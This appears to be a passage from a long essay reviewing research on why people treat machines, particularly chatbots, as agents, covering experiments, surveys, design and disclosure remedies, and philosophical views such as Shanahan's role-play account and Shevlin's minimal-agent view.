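Belief can change even reactions that seem automatic. When a face on a screen looks to one side, viewers respond faster to whatever appears there. A robot's face has the same effect, but more weakly. In an experiment that Wykowska and colleagues describe, the robot's gaze became as effective as a human's when participants believed a person was controlling it, and a human face became only as effective as the robot's when they believed it belonged to a mannequin. By contrast, people still see the Müller-Lyer illusion when they know the lines are equal. Macrine's explanation of the pull to treat machines as agents assumes that what people know about a machine doesn't affect the process by which the brain infers an agent. The gaze result makes that harder to assume in general.

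Knowledge does not affect every response, though. People open or close their own hand more slowly when they see another hand make the opposite movement. Telling participants that a human hand was a robot's did not change this effect. Seeing a human shape move seems to matter more here than any belief about it. In a related experiment, a humanoid robot's moving arm disturbed people's own arm movements until the researchers covered its body with a cloth. A text chatbot has no hand or arm to watch, so the experiments in which belief made a difference are probably the closer comparison.

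Economic games measure how people behave. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers from other people, giving up money to punish them. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, report that people did not punish a machine this way. People also cooperated less readily with a machine than with a person in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

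People can lose money to a machine without resenting it and still take the intentional stance towards it. Dennett's chess player predicts the computer's moves by treating it as rational, and need not resent it. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might reason that the machine wants to maximise its score, expect it to betray her, and betray it first. She would be treating it as an agent to which she owes nothing.

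The brain scans are open to a similar objection. Thellman and Ziemke (2019, *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*) point out that the rock-paper-scissors researchers manipulated what participants believed about their opponent's nature, then drew a conclusion about whether participants had taken the intentional stance toward it. But people can attribute goals to something they don't believe has a mind. The extra brain activity could also reflect something else people do with human opponents, such as wondering what the other person thinks of them.

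These experiments mostly used partners that could not hold a conversation. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* reports an experiment with language models. Each of 23 people had 40 spoken conversations in a brain scanner with partners labelled either human or AI, but every partner was the same AI system. When people believed the partner was human, they talked more, felt more connected and rated the conversation more highly. But the label made no detectable difference to how polite they were, how much they hedged or how positive they sounded, and they used slightly more language about mental states with the partner they believed was an AI.

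With so few participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences in politeness, but its general pattern is still informative. People who knew they were talking to a machine felt less close to it, yet spoke to it much as they spoke to a supposed human. This result fits Nass and Moon's idea of social habits better than the desktop replication does, perhaps because this machine could talk. In an older experiment with a somewhat different result, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people showed more social expressions toward an interviewer they believed to be human than toward one they believed to be a computer.

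### Surveys about consciousness

Surveys measure what people believe, or at least what they are willing to say they believe. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of 300 US residents gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. In the Global Dialogues survey, about a third of respondents had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

The share of people who now sincerely believe that a chatbot has experiences is probably lower than either figure, because the first includes people who think chatbot consciousness is very unlikely and the second includes people who believed in it only briefly.

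The respondents who did not attribute consciousness to chatbots are just as relevant to the claim that people can't help treating machines as agents. A third of Colombatto and Fleming's respondents gave ChatGPT no chance of being conscious, and about two-thirds of the Global Dialogues respondents did not report ever having believed that a chatbot was conscious. These people may still have been tempted to see chatbots as conscious, or attributed beliefs and goals to them. But most people seem able to use a chatbot without concluding that it feels anything.

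In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it than others did. If Heyselaar's novelty explanation applied to language models, one might expect the opposite. The survey doesn't establish what causes the association. Using a chatbot may make people more likely to see a mind in it, or people who already see one may enjoy using it more. Metzgar describes public attitudes as malleable and probably still shifting, so the 2024 figures may already be out of date.

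### What the tests leave out

Researchers have no agreed way to tell when somebody has taken the intentional stance. Schellen and Wykowska list some of the methods researchers have tried. One team asked people which of Dennett's three stances they had taken toward a remote-controlled chair, which requires participants to understand the terms and recognize which stance they took. Another team built mobile rubbish bins that approached litter and bowed. When children put the litter in, the team concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the bins. But a child could also do this because she had noticed that the bin stops next to litter, without attributing any intention to it.

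In any test that relies on descriptions, people may use mental words without meaning them literally, as they do with characters in a novel. Thellman and Ziemke note that people may describe a robot in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. A participant who chooses "it was trying to cheat" may only think it is the better caption for the photographs.

This rules out using the robot test to show that people sincerely believe iCub has desires. It is less of a problem for claims about the intentional stance, which Dennett introduced as a strategy that people can use without that belief. But the stance is a strategy for prediction, and people taking the test only explain something that has already happened.

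In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026), the philosopher Edoardo Datteri develops this into a broader criticism. He argues that the tests capture only half of the intentional stance. Someone who takes the stance attributes beliefs and desires to a machine and also assumes that the machine will act rationally on them. The robot test covers only the beliefs and desires.

A person can attribute beliefs and desires to a machine without assuming that it will act rationally on them. Suppose two people watch a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is low, and both say that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. The first assumes that it will do whatever is most sensible given that desire and belief. The second has only learned a rule that when it wants to recharge, it turns toward the room where it believes the dock to be. They will agree until something unusual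 happens. If somebody leaves a bin in front of the dock, the first may expect the robot to find a way round it, while the second has no reason to expect this and may move the bin. Both would choose the mental explanation in a test like Marchesi's, but only the first has taken the intentional stance in Dennett's sense.

Datteri also doubts that the mechanical explanations are free of mental content. Saying that iCub "tracked" a girl's hand seems to imply that something inside it represents where the hand is, which is close to saying it has a belief. Ratings collected before the study give this doubt some support. When 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental), the supposedly mechanical ones averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs as a result. The test may therefore miss some people who think of iCub as having inner states, and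 count others as taking the intentional stance who do not expect it to behave rationally. The 30% who leaned toward mental explanations could be too high or too low an estimate of how many people took the stance.

Both criticisms suggest that researchers should ask people for predictions. Datteri points to an experiment with one-year-olds, who watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised when the ball kept to its old curved path than when it took a new but more sensible straight one. Infants who had seen the ball take the curved path for no reason did not react this way. Thellman and Ziemke recommend tests in which an object moves while a robot is not looking and participants say where the robot will search for it. To answer correctly, participants must account for the robot's false belief.

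That second kind of test would work less well for a chatbot. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a meeting is in room 4, and the meeting then moves to room 6. She can predict that the chatbot will still answer "room 4" because that is what she typed, without attributing any belief to it. A test of whether people assume the chatbot is rational might reveal more. Such a test could ask users whether a chatbot that has just given the correct date of an invoice will put the same date in the letter it writes next. Users who treat it as a rational agent that knows the date should be confident that it will, while those who think of it as a program that generates text and sometimes contradicts itself would want to check.

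### Default, universal or unavoidable?

A tendency to treat machines as agents could be people's default without being universal, and even if it were universal, people might be able to resist it. The evidence bears differently on whether the tendency is a default, whether it is universal, and whether it is irresistible.

The evidence suggests that people don't treat robots in photographs as agents by default, since most participants preferred mechanical explanations and the pupil study found no sign that they had to suppress mental ones. Conversation may be different. Metzgar's participants spoke to a partner they knew to be an AI much as they spoke to a supposed human, as we would expect if people treat a talking machine as a conversational partner by default. But habits of speech could produce the same result, and 23 people are too few to settle the question.

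The case against a universal tendency is stronger, at least for how people describe machines and what they believe about them. In both robot studies, some people clearly favored mental explanations and others clearly favored mechanical ones, and the surveys found large groups who rejected machine consciousness. But none of these methods measures whether people feel that a machine is an agent, and the argument that people can't help treating machines as agents is most plausible for that feeling. A participant who chose a mechanical explanation for every scene might still have felt each time that iCub was acting on purpose.

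It is hardest to judge from these experiments whether the stance is unavoidable, because participants were not asked to avoid it. The politeness replication suggests that people can treat a simple program without special courtesy, even without trying to. The gaze experiments show that a belief about a machine can weaken a fast social reaction to it. Both results are about machines with few of a chatbot's social cues, and they don't show how well people would resist treating a fluent chatbot as an agent if they tried, or if its makers helped them.

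## Can wording, design, disclosure or experience weaken the pull?

Most of the remedies that researchers and lawmakers have proposed would change what people hear about language models, how the models talk, what the product looks like or what its makers disclose. They would not require people to make an effort to resist the pull. The pull might also weaken without any remedy as people gain experience.

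Researchers have tested several of these ideas on large samples, usually by asking participants how human-like a system seems or which mental capacities it has. The answers are mainly evidence of what people believe, or at least of what they say they believe. Only a few of the experiments also measured how people behaved.

### Videos and news stories

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues made three short videos about language models, one for each of Dennett's stances. The "machine" video (physical stance) explained how a model generates text. The "tool" video (design stance) covered the tasks models are suited to. The "companion" video (intentional stance) presented models as possible social partners with their own intentions.

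The researchers assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average ratings were:

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | In the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
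| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, which suggests that the video did more than tell participants what to answer. Participants may still have guessed what kind of answer the researchers expected.

The other two videos, which might serve as a remedy, did not lower the ratings. People who had learned how a model generates text attributed about as much mind to it as people who had watched no video. The emotional ratings could not have fallen much, but the cognitive ratings were above the middle of the scale and could have fallen a lot.

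Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behavior. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with access to answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half were also inconsistent, regardless of whether they were correct. For example, one answer stated that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

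The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but participants relied on Theta about equally whichever video they had seen, giving the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time in every group. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Participants who had seen it agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. For consistent answers, the figures were 87% and 85%.

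The machine video thus seems to have changed what people did but not how much mind they attributed to models. This is a single, fairly small result. The extra caution also had no obvious benefit in the experiment, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones. In everyday use, an answer that contradicts itself is probably a better sign of error than it was here.

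In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people a news story that used either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to language models. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

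Stone's result is compatible with Chen's. The companion video argued for a view of what language models are, whereas a news story can use human metaphors while reporting on something else. Readers have also seen phrases like "the AI thinks" many times, so one more article may add little to what they already believe. Chen found an effect only for the companion video, so neither study gives reason to expect that computational language would lower people's ratings. Stone could also have missed a small effect.

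Some writers nevertheless worry about the cumulative effect of such language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. They suggest that such grammar may strengthen anthropomorphism even if it does not cause it. An experiment with one article cannot test the effect of reading such sentences for years. Still, replacing "says" with "outputs" probably will not change readers' beliefs much.

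### "I", "the system" and a synthetic voice

The wording of a model's own replies might matter more, because users encounter it in every conversation. Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised developers to avoid personal pronouns, but today's chatbots constantly use "I".

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), the linguist Michelle Cohn and her colleagues tested the effects of first-person wording and a synthetic voice. They had 2,165 US adults send 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone received the same answers, except that each answer began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others. Some participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud.

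The choice between "I" and "the system" did not affect how human-like the system seemed to participants. The voice had a small effect, raising the total of five ratings (maximum 25) by about 0.7 points, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

Even this small effect is weak evidence about whether people thought the system had a mind, because one of the five ratings was for competence. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) later examined each rating separately for 1,485 of the same participants. The voice made the system seem more competent and more human-like, but it had no detectable effect on how conscious, natural or lifelike people found it. The effects on competence and human-likeness were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

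The results for trust were also mixed. Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were not generally less inclined to check its answers against other sources. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but it made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the answers about medication and a personal opinion in those about careers.

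All the answers were accurate as far as the researchers knew, so the higher ratings do not show that a voice leads people to trust a system too much. A voice that makes people believe true medical information could do them good, so the researchers suggest that a voice might help patients keep to a treatment plan. However, they also advise designers to consider alternatives to "I".

The finding about "I" is weaker evidence against changing a chatbot's wording than it looks. The pronoun appeared only in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped reading, whereas chatbots also use "I" to apologise, express opinions and make promises. Nadia responded to an apology and an assurance, and "The system found no errors" might have reassured her just as much. A better test would vary the apologies and assurances and record whether people still check the work.

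### Less human interfaces

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) compared plainer and more human versions of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told 2,400 participants in six countries that the chatbot was a language model and let them chat freely with it in their own languages.

The researchers varied the chatbot's design and, separately, its conversation. In the more human design, the chatbot had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the plainer design, it had a picture of a robot and replied in a steady, neutral manner. Its conversation was either warm and curious about the user or mostly factual.

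People rated the version they met on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like. Those who met the version that was more human in both respects rated it about 0.39 points higher than those who met the one that was plainer in both. Ratings on this scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in an earlier study by the same researchers, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation, twice the effect of the voice in Cohn's experiment.

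Designers could apply this remedy today, but its effect is moderate compared with differences between countries. In the earlier study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about food and cooking. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries only after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Still, a plain chatbot may seem more human-like in one country than a chatty one does in another.

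The earlier study also helps explain why plain design might have a limited effect. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. A developer can easily remove a name and a few emojis, but removing the ability to follow a conversation would make the product much less useful.

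Many human-like features also come from the model itself. *All Too Human* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cues that designers add on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, from cues that a model picks up because its training text consists largely of people describing human experiences. A new interface can remove the typing icon, but the model may still write as if it had a childhood unless its developers train it not to.

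More radical proposals would replace the chat window. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that chat windows copy messaging apps, so people write to a language model the way they text their friends. They note that the Claude interface puts its notice that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes in the smallest type on the page. They propose interfaces that draw attention to the data, labour and machinery behind a model, for instance by showing animations of how it works while the user waits for an answer. They also consider the opposite approach, which is to make interfaces so exaggeratedly human that users would find them unsettling.

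So and colleagues also describe two existing objects. *Be the Beat* is a boombox that contains a language-model-based system and makes music to suit the user's dancing. *Stochastic Parrot* is a feathered parrot that contains a model and perches on the user's shoulder. It is meant to show that the model imitates language without meaning anything by it. The parrot seems an odd choice for weakening the intentional stance, because people readily attribute beliefs and desires to real parrots. The boombox is more promising, though perhaps mainly because users don't have to talk to it.

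These are ideas for designers to explore. So and colleagues call their work a "design provocation", and it offers an analysis and a set of metaphors but no user study. They do cite research in which showing people several responses from a model, instead of one, encouraged critical thinking and reduced overreliance. That is evidence for making an interface slightly less smooth, which can be done without a non-human metaphor. Someone who sees three different answers to the same question has a reason to check them, even if she imagines a different person behind each one.

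The most useful comparison would be between a chatbot and a product that does the same job without conversation. Suppose Nadia's program showed each date in her letter beside the corresponding date from the invoice, with mismatches in red. She would have nothing to reply "no problem" to, and she could see whether the dates agreed. If people made fewer mistakes with such a program, researchers would still need to work out whether people did better because they no longer felt they were dealing with an agent or just because the invoices were easier to see.

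### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026.

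California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. During long conversations they must also remind these users, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

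Both laws mainly address the false belief that a person is writing the replies. That belief can do serious harm, for instance if someone sends money to a supposed lover. But Nadia would learn nothing new from either law's basic notice, because she already knows her chatbot is a program. The European exception for obvious cases would cover many people who feel the pull.

In Schimmelpfennig's second experiment, a more human design made a language model seem more human-like even though all 2,400 participants knew they were talking to one. Every participant received this disclosure, so the experiment does not show how much difference it made. To find out, researchers would have to tell only half of the users of each version that it was a language model.

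Metzgar's brain-scanner experiment, described earlier, comes closer to such a comparison because it varied only whether the partner was labelled human or AI. If its results hold in larger samples, disclosure makes people feel somewhat less close to their partner without much changing how they speak. Disclosure removes the belief that another human is present, but people can still treat the machine as another kind of conversational partner.

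Freire and colleagues expect something similar. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in humanlike language, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. People who see the face already know they are looking at a cloud, so they don't need to be told. Reminders every few hours might help users who have become absorbed in a conversation and lost sight of the fact that they are talking to an AI, but those users could exchange hundreds of messages between reminders.

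Companies also add notices about reliability. In a post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, Reinecke doubts that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough of a warning. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, she and her colleagues consider another intervention, adapted from techniques used against misinformation, though she concedes that it too may fail to override deep tendencies to anthropomorphize.

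Another weakness of a general warning is that it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike. Nadia needed to know whether the program had compared the dates with the invoices. A notice reading "No invoices were opened for this reply" would have given her a reason to check, whatever she felt about the apology. Neither law's AI disclosure would have given her that information.

### Experience and expertise

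The evidence is mixed on whether people attribute fewer human-like qualities to language models as they become used to them. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in human-likeness ratings between heavier and lighter users of AI. Chen and colleagues found signs of a decline, but only in some ratings.

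When Chen's team repeated their experiment in August 2025, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.22, down from 5.58 for the same capacities in November 2024. Ratings for emotional capacities hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But the second experiment used different participants, selected by slightly different criteria, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind.

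The team has somewhat better evidence about brief experience. Some participants rated models' mental capacities before answering questions with Theta's help, and others did so afterwards. The cognitive rating was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it among those who had watched the companion video, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after among those who had watched the tool video. The researchers found no reliable change across the video groups taken together, or in the emotional ratings.

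These results may be easier to reconcile if experience can supply different kinds of evidence. Chen's participants spent several minutes with a model that often contradicted itself, which is a good reason to lower one's estimate of its intelligence but little evidence about whether it has feelings. Somebody who uses a companion app every evening mostly sees it being attentive, and she gathers more such evidence the longer she uses it. Counting hours of use would mix these two kinds of evidence.

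Age may be a rough proxy for experience, because younger people have lived with digital technology for more of their lives. In Cohn and colleagues' 2026 analysis, participants aged 18 to 26 gave the lowest ratings for human-likeness, about 1.1 points below the overall average on a scale that goes up to 25. This gap was about twice the difference between hearing a voice and reading text. Participants in this age group also found the system less trustworthy and its answers less accurate.

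This fits Capraro's suggestion that people learn to associate fluent language with a mind. But the researchers did not measure how much experience each person had with AI, and even their youngest participants had grown up before chatbots could converse well. Also, in Schimmelpfennig's ten-country study, people's tendency to see the chatbot as human-like increased with age only until about 48 and then declined.

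Responses from older participants in Cohn's sample also show that how human-like people find a system is separate from how much they rely on it. Those aged 58 to 77 found the system more human-like than the average participant did, yet rated its answers as less accurate. Compared with younger people, they were more likely to say they would check its information about health and medication, and less likely to say so about cooking and travel. They may have had more at stake in questions about medicines.

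Technical expertise does not seem to stop people from treating AI systems as agents. Freire and colleagues observe that experts use intentional language for AI systems, and Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer. Macrine mentions people who apologise to a coding assistant because their own instructions were unclear. These examples show that experts can feel the pull, but not whether they feel it less than others do. Finding out would require comparing experts and novices in the same conversations.

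Expertise might also make it easier to switch to the design stance when the intentional stance stops working. If a chatbot cites a book that does not exist, a novice may wonder why it lied. An expert can explain the citation as a plausible continuation of the text, and will then want to check the other citations. She may still have felt as strongly as the novice that somebody was talking to her. Experience may also change whom people blame for such an error, but blaming someone is separate from judging whether the model has a mind.

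### Should designers or users do the work?

Macrine argues for correcting people's impressions of language models through interface design rather than user education, because she hypothesizes that the brain infers an agent from how a system communicates, whatever the user knows about it. If so, changing how the system communicates should correct those impressions when teaching users about it would not.

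Part of the evidence supports her. In Chen's first experiment, learning how models work did not lower participants' ratings of the models' mental capacities. In another experiment, a plainer design made a chatbot seem less human-like to people who already knew it was a chatbot. However, the two experiments used different scales, and nobody has compared a lesson with a redesign in the same group of users. Chen's lesson also lasted less than five minutes. A course in which people spent weeks predicting a model's errors might achieve more.

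The machine video did change people's conduct, reducing their agreement with inconsistent answers, although it had no effect on their attributions of mental capacities. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no universal effect of human-like design on trust or engagement. Some features that increased reported trust in Brazil could reduce it in Japan. A lesson might therefore make users more careful even if a chatbot seems just as human to them, and a redesign that changes how human it seems might not affect their caution.

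There is also a case for keeping some human-like features. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues that researchers in language technology often treat anthropomorphism as a hazard and neglect its possible benefits. Akbulut and colleagues are concerned about the risks but accept that its effects are often benign. A voice lets people use an assistant while their hands and eyes are busy. Reinecke and her colleagues note that making chatbots human-like may help students retain what they learn, but may also make the chatbots' errors harder to notice.

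In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a study of more than 2,000 conversations, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's warmth and cognitive empathy (its apparent grasp of what the user thinks) predicted both how human-like and how useful people found it. Competence predicted usefulness and trust but not human-likeness. If these associations are causal, developers can make a model more useful by making it more competent, without making it seem more human. But if they remove its warmth to make it seem less human, some users will probably find it less useful.

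Developers also have a financial reason not to weaken the pull. *The Illusion of Sentience*, a post on a blog about AI law, argues that users who become attached to a system return more often, share more data and pay more willingly, so the market favours more anthropomorphic products. This is a problem for Macrine's preference for design, because only the company can change how its chatbot talks, whereas a teacher can explain language models to students without a company's permission. The disclosure laws require a notice but let the company decide most of how its chatbot talks.

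Macrine calls her goal "epistemic alignment", meaning that users should interpret these systems as what they actually are. A designer who pursues that goal has to decide what the systems are. An interface that discourages users from attributing beliefs and desires to language models makes their impressions more accurate if the models have none, but could mislead them into attributing too little if the models have something that deserves to be called belief.

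## Is it a mistake to treat a language model as an agent?

Macrine wants interfaces that lead people to see language models as what they are, and nobody can design one without some view of whether models have beliefs and desires. A user who treats a model as an agent could be making either of two mistakes. She might attribute mental states that the model lacks, or she might be using a strategy that serves her badly, whatever states the model has. Shevlin keeps these apart by asking whether models have any mental states and, separately, whether users should attribute such states to them. The main views answer as follows:

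| View | Do models have mental states? | Should users attribute them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machine | No | No |
| Role-play | No, or no position | Yes, as they would to a character in fiction |
| Minimal agent | Perhaps a few, such as beliefs and desires | Yes, but only those few |
| Indispensability | No position | Yes, because ordinary users have no better way to predict what models do |

Little of the dispute is about consciousness. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, finds little argument or evidence for taking models' claims of consciousness seriously. It also holds that current models are more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that only recombine text.

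### Next-word prediction and misleading words

Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a language model adds "Neil Armstrong". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that she has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text, even though she seems to have asked about the Moon landing. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same process. It matters to the reader that one answer is a fact and the other is a line from a nursery rhyme, but this difference plays no special part in the prediction.

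Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, compares a man called Bob with a simple question-answering program. Alice asks each of them which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows who is asking, has some idea of what she already believes, and means to inform her. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or argue the point. The program has no such intention and no way to check. It is built around a model that predicts "Burundi" as a likely continuation of certain words, much as a person can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about twinkling. Shanahan thinks it is a serious confusion to equate predicting the word with knowing where Burundi is.

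Shanahan accepts some uses of mental words. Saying that a phone "thinks" its owner is in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell the phone to try harder. But people do encourage language models in this way, and it can work. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on reasoning tasks. After seeing this, a user may find it hard to remember that "think" was only shorthand.

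Researchers have the same habit, and Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common it is. They used a program that hides the name of a system in a sentence and estimates which pronouns would fit the gap. The sentence's score is

A = log [P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)],

which is above zero when "he" or "she" fits better than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. In a set of more than 200,000 computer science papers, the share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. A single sentence is enough to count, so long abstracts qualify more easily than short ones, and the score does not show what the researchers believed about their systems.

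The numbers show that the wording is common, but Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples to argue that it narrows research. Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model agrees too readily with its user. The name may lead them to try remedies suited to a human flatterer, such as prompts about independence and self-assertion, and to neglect causes in the training. Tests designed for humans can also miss failures that humans don't have. But Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that human analogies have helped produce advances, including step-by-step prompting, and they don't propose abolishing them. Their examples support using several vocabularies better than they support giving up mental words.

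The mindless-machine view is stronger than either of these positions. Its supporters hold that once engineers have described a model's mechanism, nothing remains for mental words to explain, because the model is "just" predicting text or multiplying matrices. Shevlin replies with an idea from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who argued that almost any complex information-processing system can be described at three levels. For the human sense of temperature, these are:

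- what the system does, which is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold (the computational level);
- the procedure, which compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors (the algorithmic level);
- the physical parts, which are nerves running from the skin through the spinal cord to the brain (the implementational level).

These descriptions complement one another. A complete account of a model's arithmetic cannot by itself show that the model has no beliefs, just as a complete account of a person's neurons would not show that the person has none.

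This refutes a bad argument against models having beliefs, but it is no evidence that they do, because we can describe a thermostat at all three levels too. As Shevlin notes, Marr's scheme did not include a psychological level, so its defenders have to add one and then show that it applies to language models.

The reply also doesn't address Shanahan's considered position. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he denies ever meaning that models are "just" predictors. He asks when "belief" is an apt word, and he thinks it most naturally applies to creatures that can go and find things out. A text-only chatbot asked whether the pot over there is full of water cannot go and look. The word becomes more apt as developers add vision, web search, the ability to run code and eventually a body. Many assistants now search the web and run programs, so by Shanahan's standard,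 people have more reason to speak of a model's beliefs today than they did in 2022.

### A character without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests how people could keep using mental words such as "wants" without holding the false belief. A chatbot's developers usually begin each conversation with hidden text that describes a character, typically a helpful assistant, and the model produces what such a character might plausibly say. Users can attribute desires to the assistant without meaning it literally, as they would to a character in a play. The paper recommends this way of thinking as an "antidote to anthropomorphism".

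An actor usually knows the part in advance, whereas a model works more like an improviser who has not settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. But if the player makes it generate that last answer again, it will sometimes name a completely different object that fits equally well. It had not chosen an object at the start. (A developer could fix this by having the program write one down where the player can't see it.)

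Regenerating answers also helps to distinguish kinds of false statement. If the answers vary widely, the model is making things up. If it repeats the same false answer, the error resembles an honest mistake, as when a model trained before the end of the 2022 World Cup names France as the reigning champions. A deceptive character may also repeat a false answer within one conversation, but will give different answers to different people. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about a car's age only to buyers who did not already know it. People can apply these tests without deciding whether a model has a mind.

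One objection is that people will not sustain this detachment. Shevlin thinks it is unstable because companies design companion apps to wear it down. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, argue that role-play is part of the problem. They fear that users move from talking as if a chatbot had some ability, to acting as if it did, and finally to believing that it does. A user who gets a correct answer about ants and termites might remark that the chatbot "understood" the difference. Later she believes it understands insects as an entomologist does and trusts its advice about the hornets' nest on her porch. She has given it a social role that requires abilities it lacks, and its convincing performance of that role misled her.

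Their argument is conceptual, and they call for experiments to test it. The evidence so far does not suggest that people take each step automatically. In Chen and colleagues' study, a video that led people to attribute more mental capacities to models did not lead them to rely on a model more. The two papers may also be describing different people, since Shanahan and colleagues recommend watching the performance as a theatre critic would, rather than as a spellbound member of the audience.

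Shevlin's deeper objection is that role-play normally requires a player. An improvised character sounds angry because a real actor intends to portray anger. Similarly, characters in a novel behave intelligibly because an author with a mind worked out what they would do. If nobody is playing the assistant, it is puzzling that people can predict it so well by asking what such an assistant would want.

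A language model's intelligence may all come from the people who wrote its training text. Shevlin compares this idea to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or a text after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits models that developers have not tuned for conversation, which drift from one voice to another, but suits current assistants less well because they keep a stable personality, take in new information and cooperate with other systems. Shanahan and colleagues had expressed a similar doubt in their paper on untuned models, where they thought the distinction between a model and its characters might begin to break down after tuning.

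The objection shows that something stable must produce the assistant's behaviour, but this need not be a second mind behind the character. Tuning might instead make one character permanent. The assistant's goals would then be the only goals in the system, and it would be less clear why anyone should call them pretended.

### Shallow beliefs and deep pains

Shevlin prefers a third view, that language models may be minimal agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. This view depends on a distinction between "deep" mental concepts, which apply only if the right kind of process produces the state, and "shallow" ones, which apply because of what the state does, whatever produces it.

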